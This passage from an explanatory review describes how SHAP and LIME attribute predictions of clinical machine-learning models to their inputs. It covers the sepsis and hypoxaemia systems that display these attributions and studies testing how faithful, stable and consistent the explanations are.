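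LIME's kernel gives more weight to patterns close to the patient, whereas Kernel SHAP gives patterns that keep almost none of the patient's feature values as much weight as those that keep nearly all of them. It does so because the former show what a feature does on its own, and the latter show what it does when nearly every other feature is present.

For the sepsis patient, with the no-signs baseline, Kernel SHAP's formula has a constant of 0.05 and coefficients of 0.30, 0.30 and 0. It matches the model's output for both the patient (0.65) and the baseline (0.05), which none of LIME's surrogates did. But it is only guaranteed to match the model at those two points. For someone with high lactate alone, the formula gives 0.35, while the model gives 0.15.

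Kernel SHAP works with any model, but its estimates are noisy and take time to compute. Each run samples different patterns, so a second run gives slightly different numbers. Chen and colleagues compared ways of reducing this noise on three datasets. Pairing each sampled pattern with its opposite made Kernel SHAP the fastest method to converge on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. On the dataset with 280 features, other sampling methods did better because they used more of their samples on features whose effects varied.

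Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that low-noise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their experiments with a model that predicts kidney failure from 333 features. The dataset covers 10,745 patient visits. Sampling is usually fast enough to explain one prediction at a time, so the computing time mainly affects anyone who wants to explain a whole dataset.

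Kernel SHAP normally fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Like LIME, it may therefore test the model on unrealistic combinations of values.

### Tree SHAP

Many clinical models, including eCARTv5, consist of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a much faster method for these models, called Tree SHAP. When a tree splits on a known feature, Tree SHAP follows the patient's branch. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. If 30 percent of those patients had a respiratory rate above 24, the branch for rates above 24 counts for 30 percent of the result.

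Repeating this for every set of features would still take far too long. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets would reach each branch. It tracks sets of different sizes separately because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on size. For a model that sums its trees, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the individual trees.

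The running time is proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of end points in any tree, and D is the greatest depth. It no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep.

*Explainable AI for Trees* added a second version that compares the patient with a set of background patients. Its running time grows with the number of background patients, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200. Each version gives the same results every time it is run, which is an advantage over LIME and Kernel SHAP, but the two versions' results differ. According to Chen and colleagues, the background version computes marginal Shapley values exactly, while the version that follows the training patients gives a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values, which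 define a missing feature differently.

By default, the standard SHAP software uses the background version if the analyst supplies background data and the other version if not. SHAP's documentation recommends supplying 100 to 1,000 background samples. Two analysts could therefore get different attributions for the same patient and model because only one of them supplied background data, and the chart alone wouldn't show why.

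For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes attributions for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer. It is faster than Kernel SHAP but only approximate.

### Reading a waterfall plot

A waterfall plot shows the attributions for one patient. It starts at the bottom with the average prediction for the background data and ends at the top with the patient's prediction. Each row adds one feature's attribution, with a red bar to the right if the feature raised the prediction or a blue bar to the left if it lowered it. The smallest attribution is at the bottom and the largest is at the top. For the sepsis patient, against the hospital population, the plot starts at 0.25. Fever adds nothing, blood pressure moves the total to 0.45, and lactate moves it to 0.65.

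The risk before the lactate result came in was 0.40, the average for patients with low blood pressure, rather than the halfway figure of 0.45. Each bar is an average over all the orders in which the inputs can be added, so the running totals between the two ends have no meaning of their own. If the lactate were normal, the score would fall by 0.50, not by the 0.20 shown in the last bar.

The plot has ten rows by default and merges the smallest attributions into one of them. For a model with 97 features, nine have their own rows and the other 88 are merged. If the merged bar is long, much of the prediction rests on features the reader can't see.

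Readers also need to check the units of SHAP values. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, the SHAP software gives values in log-odds by default. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A SHAP value of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a risk of 1 percent to 2.7 percent, but a risk of 50 percent to 73 percent. A clinician who reads SHAP values in log-odds as percentage points will misjudge the change in risk.

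The total is easy to convert back to a probability, but the individual bars are not. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the choice between explaining a model's probability, log-odds or final yes/no decision could change which feature ranked first, and even whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

A waterfall plot also can't show whether the model has learned something sensible. The guide to SHAP's *waterfall plot* uses a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowered the prediction, which looks odd. A scatter plot of many people showed that the model treated small gains as a worse sign than no gain, but it didn't show why. Similarly, a doctor who saw a slightly abnormal laboratory value lower a patient's predicted risk could not tell from that patient's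 plot whether the cause was physiology or a fault in the data.

### From one patient to a ranking

A summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows feature attributions for many patients on one chart. Each feature has a row, and each patient is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the feature's attribution for that patient, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar attributions.

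Lundberg, Erion and Lee drew a SHAP summary plot for a model of the risk of death, trained on 9,932 people from a US health survey with up to 20 years of follow-up. Age ranked first, and its dots changed smoothly from blue to red as the attribution rose. Systolic blood pressure made a large difference only for a minority of people with high readings. Many rows had long tails to the right but not to the left, so extreme measurements could raise the predicted risk much more than they could lower it.

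In a summary plot of the sepsis score, lactate's row would have dots in four places:

| Patient | Lactate's attribution |
|---|---|
| High lactate, low blood pressure | +0.20 |
| High lactate, normal blood pressure | +0.10 |
| Normal lactate, normal blood pressure | −0.10 |
| Normal lactate, low blood pressure | −0.20 |

Dots of the same colour sit in different places, which suggests that lactate's effect depends on something else, but the summary plot doesn't show what. A dependence plot can help by plotting a feature's value against its attribution and colouring the dots by a second feature. In the survey model, such a plot showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

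SHAP interaction values measure these joint effects by extending the Shapley formula to pairs of features. Each patient gets a grid of numbers, with the separate effect of each feature on the diagonal and joint effects elsewhere. For the sepsis patient against the no-signs baseline, the grid has 0.10 for lactate alone, 0.10 for blood pressure alone, and 0.40 for the two together, split into 0.20 in each of two cells. These effects match the terms of the original formula, which the ordinary attributions had merged into 0.30 for each feature. But a model with 97 features has 4,656 pairs, far too many to show a clinician.

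The most compact summary is a bar chart that ranks features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring sign. Lactate and blood pressure would each get a bar of 0.15, and fever would get none. The bars don't show whether high lactate raises or lowers the risk, or that its effect depends on blood pressure.

Averaging also mixes up the size of an effect with how common it is. For example, two other findings might each add a fixed amount to a predicted risk. One adds 0.02 and occurs in half of all patients, so its average absolute attribution is 0.010. The other adds 0.20 but occurs in only one patient in fifty, so its average is about 0.008. The ranking puts the first finding ahead, although the second raises the predicted risk ten times as much in patients who have it.

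Summary plots order features by the same average and show only ten by default, so a rare but important finding may not appear. The guide to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that this order favours broad effects and suggests sorting by the largest single attribution instead. However, one unusual patient can then put a feature at the top.

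## What have SHAP and LIME been used for in medicine?

At least one FDA-authorised product, a sepsis score, shows hospital staff SHAP values on its results screen. Developers have also used attributions to find faults in models and in hospital data. But SHAP and LIME appear far more often in research papers, as charts of what a model relied on, and few of those papers test whether the charts are right.

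### A sepsis score that displays SHAP values

Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, is for adults whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. According to the letter authorising it (FDA, 2 April 2024), the software takes up to 22 inputs from the patient's record and assigns the patient to one of four risk categories.

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces online, the model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that uses the patient's age, vital signs and blood tests. It produces a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In the validation study, doctors who reviewed the records found sepsis in 7 of the 232 patients in the low-risk category and 23 of the 33 in the very-high-risk category.

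Below the score, the screen lists the inputs that raised it, with red bars, and those that lowered it, with green bars. The length of each bar shows the size of the SHAP value. The patient on the sample screen scores 92. A respiratory rate of 63 tops the list of inputs that raised the score, followed by a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a high level of procalcitonin, a blood protein that tends to rise in bacterial infections. A platelet count of 423 tops the list of inputs that lowered it. Such lists can help a clinician catch a bad input. Adults rarely take 63 breaths a minute, so a nurse who saw that figure at the top could count again before anyone acted on the score.

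The bars are also easy to misread because they show points of the score, which isn't a probability. Fewer than half of patients who score 50 have sepsis, so a 10-point bar doesn't mean 10 percentage points of risk.

The decision summary includes a warning that the bars also don't show how much clinical weight a finding deserves. Procalcitonin had the highest total absolute SHAP value across the validation patients (26.8), while lactate, a standard warning sign in sepsis, ranked only 16th (5.0). Lactate may rank low because other inputs carry similar information, or because the software has to estimate it when nobody has measured it.

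### The reproducibility test

Prenosis tested whether the SHAP values would survive ordinary measurement error. For each validation patient, it made 200 copies of the record and added random noise to the inputs, within the limits that US laboratory rules or published studies give for each measurement. The limit was 15 percent for lactate, for example, and 1°C for temperature. It then compared the SHAP values using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is:

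ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between copies of the same patient)

Suppose the SHAP value for respiratory rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between patients and 1 point between the noisy copies of one patient. The variances are 9 and 1, so the ICC is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. If the noise made no difference, the ICC would be 1.

The target was an ICC above 0.90 for the ten inputs with the largest SHAP values overall, and above 0.75 for the other twelve. All of the top ten and eleven of the others met their targets. Temperature fell below 0.75, probably because the test added so much noise to it, since 1°C can be the difference between a normal temperature and a fever. The decision summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct".

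The test supports the claim that explanations are reproducible, but not that they are correct. A method could explain the invented sepsis score by giving fever +0.20 in every feverish patient and −0.20 in everyone else. As long as the noise rarely changed who counted as feverish, the method's ICC would be close to 1, even though the score does not use fever. A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is unfaithful either, because if noise in the inputs changes what the model computes, a faithful explanation should change too.

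Random sampling is another source of error, which the test probably can't reveal. The software estimates the SHAP values with 100 rounds of sampling and always starts its random number generator from the same seed, so two runs on the same record agree exactly and share any sampling error.

Prenosis also ran a usability study with 30 clinicians, half of them nurses. At least a day after a training session, they answered questions over a video call about a picture of the results screen, and they could consult the user manual. The questions covered whether they understood the SHAP values and found them useful. All participants passed, with scores above 90 percent.

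Trained staff can therefore read the display, but the study didn't compare it with a screen that had no bars, and no participant used it to treat a patient. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, the published validation study by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, describes better clinical decisions as a potential benefit. A later section covers an experiment on how clinicians used SHAP values from a sepsis diagnostic.

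The FDA's letter requires products of this type to give users the information they need to interpret the output, and manufacturers to test how reproducible the output is when the inputs vary. It doesn't mention SHAP, and a competitor could presumably meet both conditions without showing any attributions.

### Predicting low oxygen during surgery

Prescience, a University of Washington system, was an early attempt to give doctors Shapley values while they worked. It predicted hypoxaemia, which its developers defined as a blood oxygen saturation of 92 percent or less. One version estimated the risk for a whole operation before it began, and another estimated the risk for the next five minutes. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues built both from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*,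 2017).

The five-minute version had 3,905 features, too many to list, so the team grouped related ones. Several running averages of the patient's oxygen saturation, for example, counted as one item. The display presented the explanation as a multiplication. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times the typical level. A normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, shallow breathing by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2.

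A SHAP value of 0.64 in log-odds is much easier to read when expressed as "1.9 times the odds".

In that example, the anaesthetist can act on shallow breathing immediately but can't change body mass index. Explanations are attractive in an operating theatre mainly because they can identify risk factors that the anaesthetist can act on. In one recorded operation, the predicted risk jumped, and the display showed that a fall in the volume of each breath accounted for most of the increase. The patient's oxygen level then dropped.

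To find out whether Prescience helped, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who estimated the risk of hypoxaemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. The team split the cases into two halves. Three of the anaesthetists had Prescience's help with one half, and the other two had it with the other half, so nobody judged the same case both with and without help. The results below use the scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking:

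| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The anaesthetists saw both the predicted risk and the reasons for it when they had Prescience's help, and neither when they didn't. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the predicted risk would have scored 0.83 before surgery, better than the group did. Measuring the explanation's own effect would have required a third condition in which the anaesthetists saw only the predicted risk.

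When the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Even with the explanations, they generally couldn't recognise the model's mistakes, although they might have done even worse with the estimate alone.

The test was also easier than real practice in some ways, because about a third of the surgical moments it included came just before a drop in oxygen and the team left out ambiguous cases. The study's best-known estimate, that anaesthetists could anticipate 30 percent of hypoxaemia events with Prescience, is based on the assumption that they currently anticipate 15 percent.

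The journal version of the Prescience study appeared in 2018, when the team still planned to refine the system and its interface before hospitals could use it (University of Washington, *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery*, 2018). Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that no prospective trial has compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes around surgery.

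### Finding faults in models and data

Lundberg and colleagues also found that the predictions from the version of Prescience for use before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, a cue that had little to do with the individual patient. They found this by estimating how much of the model's accuracy came from each feature. This measure of global importance is separate from the Shapley values on the display.

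One of the hospitals was a major trauma centre, whose patients were more prone to hypoxaemia, so the hospital was a useful cue in these data, but it would not help at a third hospital. Testing the model on more patients from the same two hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the cue would have kept working. The hospital hardly mattered in the five-minute version, presumably because the monitor readings captured the difference between the patients.

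Another of their charts, a partial dependence plot, showed the predicted risk rising when patients received a high concentration of oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that this reflects how ill the patients already were. As with the asthma model, the pattern probably comes from the care that patients received. An anaesthetist who turned the oxygen down because of it could cause the hypoxaemia that Prescience was meant to prevent.

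Image models can pick up stranger cues. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, an April 2026 review by Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, describes a pneumonia model that relied on metal markers identifying the hospital, and a melanoma model that responded to the rulers doctors use to measure lesions. LIME is reasonably well suited to finding a cue like the ruler, because the ruler occupies its own patch of the photograph.

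SHAP can also help monitor a model in use. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, dividing the error for each procedure among the features, and plotted each feature's share over time.

Partway through, researchers deliberately swapped the codes for two operating rooms to imitate a software fault. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, but the plot for one of the rooms did. Another plot led them to a real, unnoticed fault, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records.

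This kind of monitoring requires knowing the right answer for each case. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but deciding whether a patient had sepsis can take a panel of doctors. According to the decision summary, Prenosis's monitoring plan for ImmunoScore uses an automated definition of sepsis instead of a panel, accepting some false positives. The company will check whether the higher risk categories still contain more sepsis, at first once a year or after 750 orders.

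It will also compare incoming data with data from an earlier period. If the data have drifted, Prenosis will notify users, withdraw the score from clinical use and look for the cause. The plan doesn't use SHAP values, but they might help find the cause by showing which input's effect on the score had changed.

### How common the tools are

Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to medical imaging, diagnosis or rehabilitation. SHAP appeared in 21 of them and LIME in about 11. Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps from the internal signals of an image network, appeared in about 12. Because the review excluded studies without explanations, its counts don't measure how common explanations are in medical AI. In anaesthesia, Wang and colleagues found that most models for predicting delirium after surgery had no explanations.

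Researchers choose a tool largely based on the type of data. Imaging studies mostly use Grad-CAM, while studies of laboratory values, clinical scores or wearable sensor readings mostly use SHAP and LIME. Wang and colleagues describe SHAP as the dominant method in anaesthesia and suggest that LIME's instability may partly explain why it is less widely used.

Many of the studies in Aravindkumar and colleagues' review used two or more methods, often SHAP and LIME, as a cross-check. Agreement between SHAP and LIME is only modestly reassuring, because both commonly test the model on unrealistic combinations of values and could be wrong in the same way.

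A typical SHAP result is a ranking of risk factors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 5,406 patients in which SHAP identified blood pressure before surgery, age, sex, the type of operation and particular anaesthetic drugs as the main influences on predictions of low blood pressure. Most of this would not surprise an anaesthetist, so the ranking is useful mainly as a sign that the model has learned something sensible. Of these factors, the drugs are the easiest for an anaesthetist to change.

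LIME and SHAP also work on text. Zamir, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data*, trained models to sort chest X-ray reports into normal and abnormal. The best model, based on the language model LLaMA-3.1, was right 98 percent of the time. SHAP and LIME highlighted words such as "opacity", "consolidation" and "pleural" as signs of an abnormal report, which the researchers took as evidence that the model's reasons were clinically relevant.

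The highlighted words are plausible, but normal reports also often contain "pleural", in phrases such as "no pleural effusion". A list of single words therefore doesn't show whether the model had learned to handle the "no". Deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the classification changed would have been a more direct test.

Researchers rarely run such tests. According to Aravindkumar and colleagues, most diagnostic studies measure the model's accuracy and then describe the explanations in words, show a few examples or collect comments from a small number of clinicians. Many imaging studies judge the heatmap by whether it looks right. Few rehabilitation studies check whether explanations stay stable when sensors are noisy, which is roughly the kind of check Prenosis ran for ImmunoScore.

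User testing is not routine either. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers and found that only 44 percent proposed any human-centred validation. Even fewer may have carried it out.

Prescience is again an exception. Lundberg and colleagues took the cases shown to the anaesthetists and compared the Shapley values with a simpler measure, the change in the model's output when they replaced one feature with typical values. Agreement between the two was 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for inspired oxygen, where 1 is perfect. Some mismatch is expected even if the Shapley values are exact, because replacing one feature at a time doesn't divide joint effects among features as Shapley's rule does.

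## How closely do SHAP and LIME explanations match the model?

SHAP and LIME usually pick out features the model uses, and do so far better than chance, but the scores they assign to those features are less reliable. LIME's surrogate can fit the model poorly even for cases close to the patient, and the two tools often name different features for the same prediction. Their accuracy is hard to pin down because a bad explanation can score well on any of the common fidelity measures. Much of the recent testing used non-medical data, such as census and freight records, so its figures may not carry over to hospitals.

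### How well LIME's formula fits

For each explanation, the LIME software reports a local R-squared, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the model's predictions for the weighted variants of the patient:

R² = 1 − [ Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

The top sum is the surrogate's error, which LIME is designed to minimise. The bottom sum is the error from guessing the average prediction, f̄, every time. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than that guess.

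When all eight on/off patterns of the invented sepsis score are weighted equally, the surrogate is off by 0.10 on each one and R² is 0.82. Narrowing the kernel width to 0.5 raises R² to 0.99, but the narrower surrogate gives a patient with no warning signs a risk of −0.34. A high R² means that the surrogate fits the cases LIME gave weight to, which may not be the cases the reader cares about.

Real models can be much harder to fit. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions for 120 people. LIME's median R² was 0.545, so for a typical person its formula captured little more than half of the variation in the model's predictions. The R² was below 0.5 for 20.3 percent of the explanations. LIME's default setting, which sorts each feature into bins,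 raised the median to about 0.62. The data are not medical, and the study covers only one model with 12 features, but Sepsis ImmunoScore is also a random forest and has more inputs.

R² can also stay almost the same when the explanation changes. Patel sorted ages into three broad bands before passing them to the model. LIME's attribution for age then changed by more than it usually did between two runs, but the median R² only fell from 0.545 to 0.544.

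SHAP has no equivalent score, because its attributions add up to the prediction by design. In Patel's test the sums were exact to about 15 decimal places, which confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of fidelity. An explanation of the sepsis patient that gave fever all the credit, 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.65, would add up just as exactly, although the model ignores fever.

The same problem affects a comparison on medical data. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain random forests trained on four public datasets, covering Caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. They scored each method as 1 minus the average gap between the explanation's prediction for each patient and the model's. SHAP necessarily scored 1.000. LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89, so its surrogate's predictions differed from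 the model's probabilities by 11 to 21 percentage points on average.

They also checked whether the surrogate and the model put the patient in the same class. Agreement ranged from 98 percent on one dataset to 54 percent on another, barely better than a coin toss when there are two classes. In the worst case, LIME's list would show a clinician the reasons behind a formula that often disagreed with the model about the diagnosis.

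### Removing the features that supposedly matter

In a removal test, researchers replace the features an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, such as the average across all patients, and measure how far the model's prediction moves. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should move a lot. For the sepsis patient, replacing lactate with a normal value lowers the predicted risk from 0.65 to 0.15, while removing the fever doesn't change it.

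Taking away almost any information will shift a prediction somewhat, so the result needs a comparison with features chosen at random. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) includes one. Its models predict how companies ship goods, so the data are not medical:

| Five features removed | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions that switched class |
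|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top five | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| LIME's top five | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

This is good evidence that both tools find features the models rely on. It doesn't show that the tools rank or weight those features correctly, since any ranking with the same five features at the top would give the same result.

An audit from August 2026 shows how easily a removal score can mislead. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested SHAP and LIME on 253 food-security records from Madagascar with 83 features. The records describe regions, not patients, though the models predict levels of malnutrition. The audit's fidelity score is:

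F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

For an XGBoost model, the score was about 0.62 both when SHAP's top 3 features were removed and when 82 of the 83 were removed. LIME's rankings gave almost the same figures. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They argue that if a model's predictions are always close to 0 or 1, they shift by a roughly constant amount whichever features are removed, so the score doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

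They may be right, but a flat line could also mean that the top three features carried the whole effect. In that case, removing 79 more would add nothing, and both tools would have worked very well. Removing three random features would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

The score is also higher when removing the top features changes the prediction less, although the audit's text describes a score near 1 as a sign that those features matter. For the sepsis patient, with normal values as replacements, an explanation that ranks lactate first scores 0.23 and one that ranks fever first scores 1.00. This affects the audit's conclusions. On its neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by under 2 percent on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16 percent. SHAP's choice looks better, but the audit's overall "Trust Score", which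 counts high values as good, was higher for LIME (0.81) than for SHAP (0.73).

### Joint effects and impossible patients

Even with a sensible formula, a removal test can fail when either of two features is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a different sepsis score gave 0.65 to anyone with high lactate, low blood pressure or both. For a patient with both signs, replacing just one with a normal value would leave the score at 0.65, so a test that removed one feature at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

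A more general problem is that the replacement values can create patients unlike any in the data. If a patient with severe hypertension has a blood pressure of 210 over 130, replacing only the first number with a hospital average of 120 gives 120 over 130. That is impossible, since the first number is the peak pressure and the second is the lowest. The model was not trained on any such patient, so its output could be almost anything. A large change in the prediction might then reflect the unrealistic record more than the feature's importance.

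SHAP and LIME share this weakness. Patel points out that both can run the model on implausible cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. A removal test that builds its cases in the same way may therefore score them too highly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) warns that fidelity scores can rise just because the explanation method and the test alter the data in similar ways. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers computer networks, notes that such a score evaluates the procedure for replacing values as well as the feature ranking.

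Replacing a yes/no feature with its average can produce a meaningless fraction, such as 0.3 of a diabetes diagnosis. Keeping these features at 0 or 1 avoids that problem. When the freight study repeated its test this way, the gap remained: 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random removal. But individually valid values can still form an impossible combination, especially when clinical measurements are correlated.

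*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* also reports that fidelity tended to be lower for cases that the models agreed on but got wrong, especially with LIME. If that holds in hospitals, explanations would be least dependable for the predictions that most need checking.

### A test on COVID-19 scans

Researchers can keep only the important parts of an image and hide the rest, instead of removing the important parts. *SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare SHAP and LIME with a model trained to explain itself. One dataset has CT scans and clinical measurements from 751 COVID-19 patients with mild or severe symptoms, and another has eye images from 100 people with and without glaucoma.

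SMILE divides each CT image into 100 patches, scores them and passes the best 30 to the part of the model that makes the prediction. Those 30 patches are the explanation. SHAP and LIME explained a sister model that lacks this selection step but processes images in the same way. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidence when only marked regions remain, COVID-19 CT | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
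| The same, glaucoma | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Largest change in the explanation after a small change to the image, COVID-19 CT | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| The same, glaucoma | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE scored best in every row, but the comparison favours it because it was trained with most of the image hidden, while the sister model was trained on whole images. Hiding 70 percent of a scan would probably make the sister model less confident even if SHAP and LIME had marked exactly the right regions. A result for 30 random patches would have shown how much of the drop in confidence came from the hiding alone.

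SMILE's 30 percent loss of confidence on the CT scans is also odd, since its design is supposed to base the prediction on the selected patches. The comparison doesn't explain the loss. So the test supports the idea that training a model to select its own evidence can help, but it can't show how unfaithful SHAP and LIME were to the model they explained.

### Checking against what the model does

The cleanest way to check an explanation is to use a model whose workings are known. The sepsis score ignores fever, so an explanation that attributes any of the score to fever is wrong. LIME's developers took this approach when they counted how many of the words a simple classifier used appeared in LIME's explanations. But a model simple enough for this check may be much easier to explain than the one a hospital uses.

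Knowing a model's rules doesn't always settle how much credit to give each feature, either. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. All 207 of its rules can be inspected, and several can apply to one patient. If three rules all point to high risk and only one mentions body mass index, changing that value may not change the prediction, even though it was part of the reasoning. Umbrico and colleagues therefore treated SHAP and LIME as reference points, not as the truth, when they compared the two tools with their own ranking on 3,670 cases.

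Another option is to nudge each feature of an ordinary model by the same amount and see whether the features with large attributions move the prediction most. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* for models of house prices and wine quality. They compared the ranking of features by attribution with the ranking by effect on the prediction, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random attributions would score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 on the housing data and 0.29 on the wine data, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31.

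Between 26 and 33 percent of the features that the tools marked as irrelevant still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation. The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order. In 33 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the tool and the dataset, the ratio between the top two features' attributions didn't match the ratio between their effects.

Some of this mismatch arises because SHAP and the nudging test measure different things. In the earlier intensive care example, SHAP correctly applied its own rule and gave lactate six times as much credit as blood pressure, although making either one normal would lower the score equally.

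### Stability under reruns and small changes

LIME is less repeatable than SHAP because of its random sampling. When Patel ran each method again on the same people, the feature rankings from two runs had a typical correlation of 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features generally stayed the same. The attribution values varied more than the rankings, and LIME's values for age were about five times as noisy as SHAP's.

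SHAP was less stable when the input data changed than when the method was simply rerun. Sorting ages into three bands left 94 percent of people with the same predicted class but a clearly different SHAP attribution for age. A hospital might make such a change without much thought, for instance by recording age in decades. Some of the shift in attributions was legitimate because the model received a different input, but checking that accuracy had held up would not have revealed that the explanations had changed.

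Results also conflict on which method gives steadier explanations. On medical data, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *ProfileXAI*, measured how much explanations changed when the patient's data changed slightly. For heart disease, the score was 0.16 for LIME and 1.76 for SHAP, where lower is steadier. For thyroid cancer recurrence, the gap was smaller, with 1.65 for LIME and 1.97 for SHAP. Ralinirina and colleagues found SHAP clearly steadier on their tree-based models. The studies used different models and formulas. LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values can also be in different units, so a raw comparison of how much they change may partly reflect a difference in scale.

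Corrales and colleagues also measured infidelity, the gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that occurs. LIME did better on the thyroid data, with 0.08 against SHAP's 0.23. On the heart data the scores were 0.30 and 0.36, but they varied so much between patients that the difference means little. Across all the tests, each method leads on some measures, although SHAP's most impressive score, the perfect sum, is the least informative.

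An explanation can score high on stability even when it is empty. In the Madagascar audit, SHAP's best stability score, 0.978 out of 1, was for the XGBoost model, where SHAP had sometimes given every feature an attribution of zero. An explanation that gives every feature zero both before and after a small change to the data counts as perfectly stable.

### How often the two tools agree

On medical data, agreement between SHAP and LIME ranges from almost none to fairly strong. Rehman and Mun (2026), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models*, trained five tree-based models to detect seizures in recordings of brain activity, mainly from children. They compared the tools' lists of top features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.239 and ranged from 0.185 to 0.280 across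 the models.

For one five-second recording of a seizure, SHAP and LIME each listed ten features and had three in common, so they shared 3 of 17 distinct features, or 0.18. Rehman and Mun take the overall result as a sign of consistency between the methods. The overlap is well above chance, since two random lists of ten from the several hundred features available would usually share none. But a doctor who saw only one list would miss most of the features on the other.

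Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five kinds of model on the blood tests of 615 people, most of them healthy donors. The study counted how many of SHAP's top five features were also in LIME's top five, for each model and each of four stages from healthy to cirrhosis:

| Model | Average number of shared features, out of 5 |
|---|---|
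| Logistic regression | 2.50 |
| Support vector machine | 3.00 |
| XGBoost | 3.50 |
| LightGBM | 3.75 |
| Random forest | 4.00 |

The data have only 12 features, so two random lists of five would share about two. The result for logistic regression, the easiest of the five models to interpret, is therefore close to chance. Part of the reason may be that SHAP's ranking was an average over 50 people and all four stages, while LIME's came from one representative patient per stage.

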